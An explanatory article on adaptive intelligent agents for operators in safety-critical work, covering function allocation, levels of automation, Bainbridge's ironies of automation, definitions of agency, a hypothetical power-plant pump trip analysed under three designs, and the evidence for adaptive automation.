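# Intelligent agents that adapt to context for human operators in safety-critical work

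## Human operators and the limits of a fixed division of work

Intelligent agents for safety-critical work are computer systems that estimate what is happening in a process and what its operator is trying to do, and adapt their behaviour accordingly. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the process and is responsible for the outcome, such as a pilot, a control-room operator in a power plant or the supervisor of several uncrewed aircraft. Conventional automation in these workplaces is scripted. It gives the response its designers fixed for each condition they foresaw, whether the operator is idle or overloaded.

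Research on adaptive automation began in the 1970s in response to a problem with the work that scripted automation leaves to people. Once machines handle routine control, the operator mostly monitors, but must diagnose anything that looks wrong and take over by hand if the automation cannot handle the problem. The operator is there largely for these few minutes of diagnosis and manual control, which can come after hours of monitoring.

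### A pump trips during start-up

In a hypothetical gas-fired power plant, a supervisor and two operators are working through a 140-step start-up procedure that takes most of a shift. At step 74, they are slowly heating the boiler. Pump A feeds it water, and an automatic controller adjusts a valve to keep the water level steady. Pump B is ready as a backup, but its automatic standby start is meant for normal running, and the crew does not enable this feature until step 90.

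A strainer upstream of pump A has been clogging for ten minutes. As the flow weakened, the controller opened its valve wider, so the water level stayed flat and nobody saw a trend. Now the pump's own protection system stops it because the inlet pressure is too low. A dozen alarms go off within seconds, most of them caused by the pump stopping. In about eight minutes the water will fall to the limit at which another protection system shuts off the burners, and the crew will lose most of the shift's work.

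The crew must notice which alarm points to the cause and that the level has begun to fall. They must decide whether the blockage affects only pump A or the line that feeds both pumps, because a blockage in the shared line would trip pump B too. They must also choose whether to hold the start-up or back out of it. Then they have to turn the burners down, start pump B by hand, bring the level back without overshooting, and send someone to the strainer. Before going on to step 75, they need to check which finished steps the trip has undone.

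### Who does what, and how much

Function allocation means deciding which functions people perform and which machines perform (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). In the example, the designers gave control of the water level to a machine and the start-up sequence to the crew. Research on such choices goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts published eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. He considered people better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed and repetition. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) found the list still in use sixty years later. Inagaki also describes two cruder methods. Designers can automate everything that technology allows and leave the rest to the operator, or automate only where a machine costs less than paying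 a person.

All of these methods divide the work only once. Inagaki gives the airliner as a counter-example. Pilots usually control both the steering and the vertical path at take-off, hand the vertical path to the autopilot during the climb, hand over the steering as well in cruise, and take one or the other back for the descent. If a designer had to assign each function permanently to the pilot or the autopilot, none of the four possible designs would be practical. Operators also tire, so a function that suits them at the start of a shift may not suit them at the end.

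Allocation is also a matter of degree. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced levels of automation while reviewing how people control undersea vehicles remotely. Inagaki reproduces the ten-level version, which the table below applies to the decision about pump B.

| Level | What the computer does after pump A trips |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
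| 2 | Lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one: start pump B |
| 5 | Starts pump B if the operator approves |
| 6 | Starts pump B after a set time unless the operator vetoes it |
| 7 | Starts pump B, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Starts pump B and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Starts pump B and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
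| 10 | Starts pump B and ignores the operator |

Up to level 5, nothing happens without the operator's consent. A single level is too coarse to describe most real systems, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and gives each its own level. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, for example, tracks other aircraft and predicts conflicts automatically, but only tells the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre and may disregard the advice if it is plainly wrong, so the system is at level 4 for decisions.

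The best level of automation can depend on what one measures. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of part of a nuclear emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube, in which level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the lowest cognitive workload. Because the operators were also simulated, the result is more useful as an example of this conflict than as evidence of which level is best.

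Mental workload is the demand of the work relative to the operator's capacity at that moment. An operator who ticks off a step every few minutes has capacity to spare. Just after the trip, the same operator has alarms to read, a pump to start and a technician on the telephone. A request to confirm a valve position, trivial at step 73, may now exceed the operator's capacity.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow. Here, the operator would need to know that pump A has stopped, that the boiler is getting no water, and that the burners will go out in about eight minutes. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argue that maintaining this awareness takes work and competes with the task in hand for the same mental resources. A crew member fully absorbed in starting pump B may therefore stop following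 the water level.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of what automation does to the operator's job. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but the operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. Bainbridge noted that in process plants, normal running and shutdown might be automatic while people handled start-up and abnormal conditions. The crew at step 74 has to handle start-up and an abnormal condition at the same time.

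Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners make it swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now control the process like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

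Diagnosis has the same weakness, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on operators who had learned by manual control, and that later generations would not have that knowledge. Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The pump crew has eight minutes, though it helps that they have been working the plant by hand.

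Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more variables, no person can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can no longer do so, as the level controller did with the clogged strainer.

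Bainbridge also found an irony in the obvious remedy of more training, since the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on it. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so the plant depends on people trained to follow instructions to work out what to do when the instructions do not cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument to the whole discipline, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability even though few of its remedies would work without that variation.

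Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no new experiment. It draws on a few earlier studies and on general findings about skill and memory, which make its argument plausible but do not measure the size of the effects.

### Out of the loop

This argument predicts the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has not been controlling a process notices its failures later, or handles them worse, than one who has. In a review for the US Navy, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) found few experiments on the problem, and their results were mixed.

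The clearest support came from Wickens and Kessel in 1981. Their subjects had to detect a sudden change in the behaviour of a tracking system, and those who only watched it were slower than those who also steered. In a helicopter simulation, pilots also responded more slowly to unexpected events in the hover when they used automatic altitude-hold, although it improved performance and kept workload low. Fuld, Liu and Wickens got the opposite result in 1987 with a task of assigning customers to queues. People caught more wrong assignments when they believed a computer was making the assignments, but they were watching a replay of their own earlier session and may have recognised the hard cases. Kibbe and Wilson found that automation made no difference to how much people remembered from a threat display. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the disadvantage of only watching might be limited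 to tracking and other motor tasks.

Later evidence suggests that automation often worsens the human response when it fails, but that this is avoidable. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe the conventional view as a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens the response to failure. They give the crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case of such failure. Yet they also cite a 2010 study in which more automation improved routine work without necessarily degrading the response to failure, and they suggest that intuitive displays and training for the unexpected can reduce this effect. In the example, the operator's response would depend largely on whether any display showed the valve slowly opening.

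Telling operators to watch more closely does not solve the problem. McDaniel, whom Parasuraman and colleagues quote in the Navy review, considered a fighter pilot using imperfect automation. A pilot who watches it continuously can intervene in about a second. One who is busy with something else needs several seconds to find out what has failed and act, and in many situations the aircraft will not survive that long. The pilot therefore cannot safely look away, so the automation frees no attention for other tasks.

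### Changing the division during operation

Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, proposed instead that the division of work not be fixed in advance. According to Inagaki, the idea emerged from an Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit that began in 1974. The researchers found situations where the pilot and computer chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. Since either could often do a given task acceptably, Rouse saw no reason to assign it permanently to one of them. Rouse set out this idea, which became known as adaptive aiding, in *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (1976).

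*Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) describes the simulator that the group built to study this problem. The task resembled the pump crew's on a smaller scale. A volunteer flew a mapped route with a joystick while watching dials for subsystems such as fuel and hydraulics. When a needle pointed down, the volunteer called up a checklist and worked through it on a keypad. The team planned to vary the workload by making the flying harder and the failures more frequent.

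They modeled the work as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and two very different servers, the pilot and the computer, handle them. The design question is when the computer should start taking tasks. Queueing theory already had a solution for a single server with switching and waiting costs: the server turns on when the number of waiting tasks rises above some threshold *M*, and off again when it falls to a lower threshold *m*. The gap between the thresholds prevents needless switching. By 1979 Chu and Rouse had studied a rule of this general kind. Bainbridge reports that their computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, but only when three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

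Bainbridge reviewed this work in 1983 and saw promise in it, but cautioned that operators, like members of any team, must know which tasks the computer is handling. Pilots were harder to convince. Rouse recalled that their first comments, in 1974 and 1975, ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 their comments were positive but still conservative.

Military programmes took up the idea. The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the Pilot's Associate, a set of aids that acts like a junior crew member (an "associate system"). The Navy ran a research programme on adaptive function allocation for cockpits. Hancock and colleagues date its start to 1980, but *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) covers its third and fourth years, which suggests a start around 1990. Morrison defines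 adaptive automation as automation with some freedom to switch itself on or off, or to change the form of the operator's task, whereas an adaptable system changes only when the operator asks.

The Navy's researchers expected this to hold workload near its best level and keep pilots involved, but they acknowledged that nobody had reliably shown that it did so in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. Morrison's report charts the possible designs, with a plus sign for those that seemed to help, a minus sign for those that did harm, a question mark where results conflicted, and a scratching head for combinations with little or no data.

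## What separates an adaptive agent from scripted automation

The Navy programme's definition of adaptive automation is so broad that it covers even the automatic standby start on pump B, which switches itself on and is among the simplest kinds of automation. To distinguish adaptive agents from scripted automation more clearly, we need exact definitions and difficult cases to test them on.

### Definitions

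In scripted automation, designers fix a response to each condition they foresee. This suits repetitive work where "all possible scenarios can be anticipated and scripted" (*Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, 2026). A script can read sensors, branch and loop. The standby start is a one-line script that starts pump B if the feature is on and pump A stops.

An adaptive system changes its own behaviour to fit the situation, without being told to each time. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, compare a good one to a skilled human assistant who helps without being asked. In the cycle they describe, sensors and data feeds supply information about the context, which is the state of the process, its surroundings, the task and the operator. The system assesses this information, selects a change, carries it out, and undoes it once the reason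 for it has passed. In their example, physiological sensors indicate a high workload, so the system takes over the less important tasks until the operator has finished the critical one. Other adaptations change the timing of tasks, or the content and format of displays.

An adaptable system changes its behaviour only when the operator asks. Feigh and colleagues treat that request as a trigger (a condition that starts or ends an adaptation), so their framework covers both adaptive and adaptable systems. The difference still matters in a control room, because operators know about the changes they requested but may miss those the system makes on its own.

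"Agent" is hard to define. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They accept that a pocket calculator would qualify, and offer the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. This excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally affect its later input and it is inactive between runs. The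 definition still includes a thermostat, which they accepted as a risk of proposing any definition.

A more recent definition is stricter. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set three conditions for what they call functional agency:

- The system generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
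- When that relationship changes, it adapts its behaviour so as to keep up or improve its performance.

In safety-critical work, an intelligent agent is roughly a system that holds goals, models its situation, and chooses or plans actions to reach those goals. It has freedom only over the means, so someone else, such as an operator in a control room, can still set the objective.

A system can be both scripted and adaptive, because "adaptive" means that its behavior changes with the context, and "scripted" describes where its responses come from.

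### Four properties that come apart

Descriptions of intelligent systems often conflate four properties, though each can occur without the next: sensing the context, choosing actions based on goals, planning several steps ahead, and learning.

Feigh and colleagues give the example of a car's map display that zooms out at motorway speed. The display senses context but has no goals. A rule ties its scale to the car's speed, and nothing in the software represents where the driver is going or why. Russell and Norvig make the same point with an automated taxi. A reflex taxi brakes whenever it detects brake lights ahead, while a goal-based taxi predicts that the car in front will slow down and brakes because no other action avoids hitting it. The two may behave identically on a dry road. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi needs one new fact, how well its brakes work in the wet, to change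 all the behaviour that depends on braking, whereas somebody has to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules.

A system can also have a goal without planning ahead. Suppose a feedwater aid predicts where the boiler's water level will be in thirty seconds for each of five valve positions, and picks the position that brings the level closest to the target. The aid compares outcomes with a goal but looks only one move ahead, so it could never find a plan in which the crew first turns the burners down to gain time to start a pump.

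A car's route planner can plan without learning. It can work out hundreds of turns and still send the driver to the same closed bridge every morning until someone corrects the map. A system can also carry out a long sequence of steps without having planned it. Russell and Norvig describe a wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow, checks inside, and then pulls the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times. The sequence comes from evolution, and the wasp doesn't plan or revise it.

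The four properties do not build on one another in a fixed order either, since an agent can learn without planning. Miehling and colleagues note that some robotic grippers adjust how they grasp after a failure, which requires no multi-step plan. The term "adaptive" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. Franklin and Graesser list it as another word for learning from experience, but adaptive systems in Feigh and colleagues' sense need not learn at all and may respond to a given context the same way on every shift.

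### Cases near the boundary

The table applies the four properties to six systems that are hard to classify. It covers what each system does in service and excludes anything that happened during design.

| System | Senses context | Chooses by goals | Plans ahead | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | No, it compares with a setpoint | No | No |
| Warning suppression at take-off | Phase of flight | No | No | No |
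| ACAS X collision avoidance | Motion of nearby aircraft | Only through stored costs | No | No |
| Autopilot with many modes | State of the flight | Only through setpoints | No | No |
| Very large rule base | Yes | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Usually not |
| Language model following a fixed procedure | Yes | Within a step | Within a step | Usually not |

The literature disagrees about whether a thermostat is an agent. Franklin and Graesser's definition includes it, while Miehling and colleagues' definition and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) exclude it, the latter because it does little more than compare the temperature with a setpoint. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the frame of reference, including where one draws the boundary around the device and what one takes its goal to be. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues,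 2022) offers a more practical test, defining agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. An installed thermostat fails this test. If an electrician wired it to a cooler by mistake, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

Modern airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing to avoid interrupting the pilot. Feigh and colleagues rightly count this as adaptation, since the behaviour changes with the context and the pilot does not have to ask. It is also scripted, because engineers decided which warnings to hold back and in which phases of flight. Some of the benefits people hope to get from adaptive systems may therefore not require an intelligent agent, and an experiment in which an adaptive display helped its operators is not automatically evidence that intelligent agents help.

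ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, is harder to classify because no person wrote its responses. Engineers supplied a model of how encounters between aircraft unfold and a way to score the outcomes. Before any flight, an algorithm used these to calculate the expected score of each possible advisory in each situation. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), one member of the family has five tables, one for each advisory it might have issued last, and each table covers nearly 90 million encounter states. In flight, the system estimates the current state, looks up the scores and issues the advisory with the best one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that it also adds some penalties during the lookup, to meet requirements that are difficult to express in the model. Because an algorithm did the reasoning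 about goals and consequences before the flight, ACAS X works in the air much like a script, though one too long for a person to have written.

Whether such a system takes over the flying is a separate matter. Feigh and colleagues cite a third-generation system that does so when a collision is imminent, because human reflexes are sometimes too slow. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes a system that alerts the pilot by sound and display and requests a vertical speed, such as a descent no faster than 500 feet per minute. If an autopilot instead flew the ACAS X advisory and then informed the pilot, the system would move from level 4 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it would still arrive at the advisory in the same way.

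An autopilot with many modes is still scripted automation, because engineers wrote both the modes and the automatic transitions between them. It is adaptable when the pilot selects a mode, and adaptive when it changes from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. That altitude is a goal only in the limited sense that a thermostat's setpoint is one. Adding modes may make an autopilot much harder to understand, but it does not turn it into an agent.

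Whether a system with a **very large rule base** is scripted depends on what the rules state, not on how many there are. Ten thousand rules of the form "if this alarm, then that action" make a long script. Other rules record knowledge, such as "a blocked inlet line starves every pump it feeds", and a general program combines them to pursue a goal. Such a system can reach conclusions that no individual rule contains. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) includes the first generation of expert systems, which reasoned from this kind of stored knowledge, among its examples of intelligent systems.

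**Language model following a procedure.** Whether a language model following a procedure counts as an agent depends on who controls the order of the steps. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) explains that the model in a workflow follows a predefined process, whereas an agent directs its own process and use of tools. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) likewise separates systems that execute a plan hardcoded by a developer from those that receive a high-level goal and formulate the plan themselves. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that most of the business deployments observed were workflows with some agentic steps. A language model that walked the crew through the 140-step start-up would follow a scripted sequence, but would work out for itself how to interpret a vague step or answer a question about it. If step 75 assumed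 that pump A was running and it was not, a strict workflow would stop or carry on regardless. An agent in charge of its own process might reorder the steps, which could rescue the start-up or take the crew outside an approved procedure.

### The objection that every program is a script

A sceptic can argue that all these distinctions are illusory because a computer does what its code specifies. Even the most sophisticated planner will produce the same output every time if it has the same code, inputs and random numbers. On this view, the designers fixed the planner's responses by writing its code, so it is just a script that is hard to read.

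Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour as a mathematical function that pairs every possible history of perceptions with an action. In principle, one could write out that function as a table of conditions and responses, which looks very much like a script.

Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which describes the behaviour from outside, from the agent program, which produces it. Engineers and schoolchildren once looked up square roots in printed tables, but a calculator now gets the same answers from a five-line program. For most tasks, a complete table would be too large to build. Russell and Norvig estimate that a lookup table for chess would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The designers of a chess program therefore cannot have fixed its responses one by one, and they usually cannot predict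 its next move without running it.

An adaptive agent works out its response from a model of its goals and situation, whereas scripted automation follows responses that a designer listed. The definition of an agent does not exclude deterministic systems, so a planner can be fully deterministic and still be an agent.

To tell an adaptive agent from scripted automation, one has to ask both whether a person wrote the response and whether the system derives it during operation, from goals and facts that it represents separately. The second question is needed because some responses are neither written by hand nor derived in this way. Nobody wrote out the entries in ACAS X's tables by hand, and the aircraft does not work them out in flight. The same is true of a neural network that has learned to turn sensor readings directly into control movements. A simple check is to change a goal or a fact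 and see what else has to change. A planner that receives a new goal, or learns that a valve has jammed, produces a different plan with no further work from its designers. ACAS X would need new tables if its designers changed the costs, and an ordinary script would need new rules.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) addresses a more philosophical version of the objection, that algorithms leave no room for *real* agency. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a system does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The paper argues that if such explanations are useful, perhaps even indispensable, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. Operators don't need to settle this question, but they do need to predict what the system will do. They can predict scripted automation if they know the script, but to predict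 a planner they need to know its goal and what information it has about the plant.

Even after this repair, the boundary is a matter of degree. People still choose a planner's goals, the actions open to it and the facts its model can express, so it can never propose an action they left out. The definition in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, allows for this by requiring only that a system determine part of the path from objective to action during operation. The monograph contrasts a robot arm that repeats a predetermined weld, perhaps with very precise feedback control, with an arm that receives a desired outcome, selects a grasp, detects that the grasp has failed and tries another. Most real systems lie somewhere between these, and a system may be scripted in only part of a task. Asking which decisions a system leaves open until it is running is therefore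 more informative than asking whether it is an agent.

### The pump trip under three designs

The trip at step 74 shows these differences in practice. Pump A has stopped, pump B's standby start is off until step 90, and the crew has about eight minutes before the burners shut down.

Under the **scripted** design, every component does what its designers specified. The protection system stops pump A. A dozen alarms appear in order of arrival. The standby start does nothing because it is off. The level controller had already been opening its valve to make up for the clogged strainer. As the water falls, the controller opens the valve further, so pump B will deliver a surge when somebody starts it. The procedure display still shows step 74. The crew must handle everything else.

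The **adaptive** design adds a stored response to a feed-pump trip. The display groups the alarms caused by the trip under the one that points to its cause. It also shows the water level and the time remaining, postpones routine requests for confirmation, and opens the page on changing pumps. This could save the crew a minute or more of searching. But suppose the designers wrote that page for normal running, and its first step is to check that pump B has started automatically. If the trip happens during start-up, pump B will not have done so. The system has detected a pump trip, but its designers did not foresee one during start-up, and it cannot detect that the page does not fit the situation.

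A **planning** system would rank its goals: protect the boiler and pumps, avoid a burner shutdown, and save the start-up if possible. It would also have a model of the pipework, the water balance and the conditions each step of the procedure requires. From the records, it might find that the pressure in the shared line stayed normal while the pressure at pump A's inlet fell, which points to a problem with pump A's own strainer. Pump B should then be safe to start. The model also predicts that less heat will boil away less water. If halving the heat halves the loss, the eight minutes become about sixteen. The resulting plan, which nobody scripted for step 74, is to turn the burners down, partly close the valve, start pump B, watch its inlet pressure, return the valve to automatic control and send someone to the strainer. The system would then list the completed steps that had depended on pump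 A.

The planner can fail when its model is wrong. If a technician has closed the valve that isolates pump B and nobody has recorded it, the system will recommend starting a pump that cannot deliver water, and the recommendation will look as well reasoned as a correct one. A carefully written page for pump trips during start-up would serve the crew better than a planner with a poor model. The planner also might not learn from the event. If the strainer clogged again a month later, the planner could produce the same plan with the same estimate of how often strainers clog.

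The best opportunity to help came before the trip, when the valve opened steadily for ten minutes while the level stayed flat. A system that modelled how valve position relates to flow could have flagged this as odd, but so could a one-line script, if a designer had thought to write it.

### Autonomy and intelligence

How much the planning system may do by itself is a separate question of autonomy, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. With low autonomy, the system would often pause to show the crew its plan and wait for approval. With high autonomy, it would choose a plan, carry it out and inform the crew afterwards. Intelligence concerns how good the agent's decisions are. In the tradition Molina describes, an agent acts rationally when its decisions aim to achieve its goals as fully as possible,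 given limited information and resources.

"Autonomy" has several meanings in this literature, which are easy to confuse. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions, so autonomy depends largely on learning. In *Agentic Software Engineering*, it means formulating a plan rather than executing a given one. A system could have a lot of autonomy in either sense and still need permission for every action.

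A system can have high autonomy, meaning freedom to act unsupervised, with minimal intelligence. The protection system that stopped pump A compares one pressure with one limit and acts without human approval. Its designers gave it that freedom because the decision is simple and a delay could wreck the pump. Conversely, a planner that produces an excellent recovery plan but can only display it has no freedom to act on the plant. Franklin and Graesser quote an early description of software agents that treats autonomous execution and reasoning about a domain as "orthogonal", meaning that a system's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

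In practice, how well a system chooses and how much freedom it has affect each other. People tend to delegate more to a system that chooses well, and a system that must correct its plan every second cannot wait for someone to approve each correction. Still, a designer can often improve a system's choices without giving it more freedom. *A Capability Framework* recommends aiming for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. For the pump crew, that might mean a planner that turns the burners down by itself, since this gains time and is easy to reverse, but lets the operator decide whether to start pump B.

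## The argument for adapting to context, premise by premise

The case for adaptive systems rests on four premises:

1. Operations meet situations that no designer scripted.
2. The help an operator needs varies with the situation.
3. A machine can tell well enough what help the operator needs.
4. Acting on that judgement gains more than its errors and changeovers cost.

If all four premises are true of the same work, adaptive systems should do better there than fixed automation, which gives the same help throughout. The conclusion covers only some safety-critical work, so one good example would be enough, provided all four premises are true of it. It would not be enough for unscripted situations to arise in power plants if machines could judge people's needs only in a video game.

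Premise 4 is almost the conclusion itself, because a system whose advantages over fixed automation outweigh its disadvantages is the better system. Premises 2 and 3 explain where those advantages could come from. The argument needs premise 1 because engineers can also script adaptations, as they did to hold back minor warnings during take-off. If they could foresee every situation, they could script every adaptation needed, and an agent that reasons would be unnecessary.

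### Situations that no designer scripted

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a script that kept running after its assumptions had failed. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added MCAS to bring the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor reported a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

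On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed several contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading set off MCAS, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but thought the investigators gave too little weight to how the crew handled the aircraft.

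MCAS sensed its context and acted without a request, so it was adaptive as well as scripted. But it had no representation of its rule's purpose. A system with even a crude model of flight could have flagged it as anomalous when one sensor indicated a near-stall and the other did not.

A sceptic will answer that MCAS was a bad script and needed only a better one. Boeing's repair supports this view. The revised software does nothing if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it acts only once for each high reading. Sensors fail often enough that engineers could have written these rules before the first flight.

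Engineers add missing lines one at a time, but the number of cases doubles with each piece of equipment that may be working or not. A plant with twenty such pieces has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible states, without counting the order in which things fail. Most of these will never occur, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. The designers missed the pump trip during start-up, for example.

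Although this shows that scripts have gaps, a system that reasons may not fill them. Waymo's driverless cars predict what other road users will do and plan a path accordingly. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Yet on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

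Neither half of this record applies easily to a cockpit or control room. A driverless car has no operator aboard to be confused by it or to rescue it, and the 82% figure compares the cars with human drivers, not with scripted automation. The closure is still instructive because roadworks are common but laid out differently at each site, and reasoning was supposed to handle this kind of variation.

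In an early study of planning aids for pilots, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) observed that such tools often have incomplete models of the world, which makes the tools brittle in situations their designers did not anticipate. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in adaptive automation. Their review of 14 empirical papers, *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, concluded that adaptive automation is effective at detecting and correcting faults within the limits it was designed for, while a human operator deals better with unexpected incidents.

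Premise 1 is true, but it supports keeping a capable person in charge at least as much as it supports giving that person an intelligent agent. An agent will cover more situations than a script if its model is good, but there will be some that neither covers.

### Help that varies with the situation

Premise 2 is the least controversial of the four. Feigh and colleagues tie people's needs to their current task, their surroundings and their mental state, including fatigue and stress. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, points out that both too much work and too little are bad for safety. A level of automation that prevents overload on the approach to an airport may therefore leave the pilot bored in cruise.

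The classic experiment here dealt with inattention, and perhaps boredom. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had volunteers fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. The volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they were supposed to notice anything the automation missed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then gave it back. In a second group, only the volunteers whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did this. For the control groups, engine monitoring stayed automated throughout.

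During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at detecting automation failures. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, both adaptive groups detected significantly more of them, even though the automation was doing the monitoring again. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the improvement at about 66%.

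This is good evidence that people need different things at different times. A volunteer who had not touched the engine task for 40 minutes benefited from doing it for a while, although doing it all the time would have added to the workload. But the first group switched on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well its members were doing, and it improved too. The variation in needs may therefore be regular enough for a timetable to handle, in which case no one needs a system that assesses those needs.

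Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, also used a timetable. Participants did a demanding control task while watching a gauge as a secondary task. Automation helped with the control task 20, 40 or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and the experimenters compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control. A thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, lists thirty participants.

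The level of automation largely determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave better awareness but did not improve performance or make the workload feel lighter. The share of time the automation was on largely determined how heavy the workload felt and how well people watched the gauge. They watched it better the longer the automation was on. However, low-level automation did not give the best performance at the longest automation time, so a designer cannot simply pick the best level and the best timing separately and combine them.

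One reason to think that a timetable will not always be enough is that operators need different kinds of help, and the wrong kind can be worse than none. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2013 experiment by Taylor and others, in which students drove a simulated ground vehicle while watching for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive help that matched the mental demands of the task improved performance more than fixed automation did. Help that did not match was much less effective and sometimes increased the workload. In an air traffic control task that Kaber and others ran in 2005, students did better when adaptive automation helped them gather information or carry out actions than when it helped with analysis and decisions.

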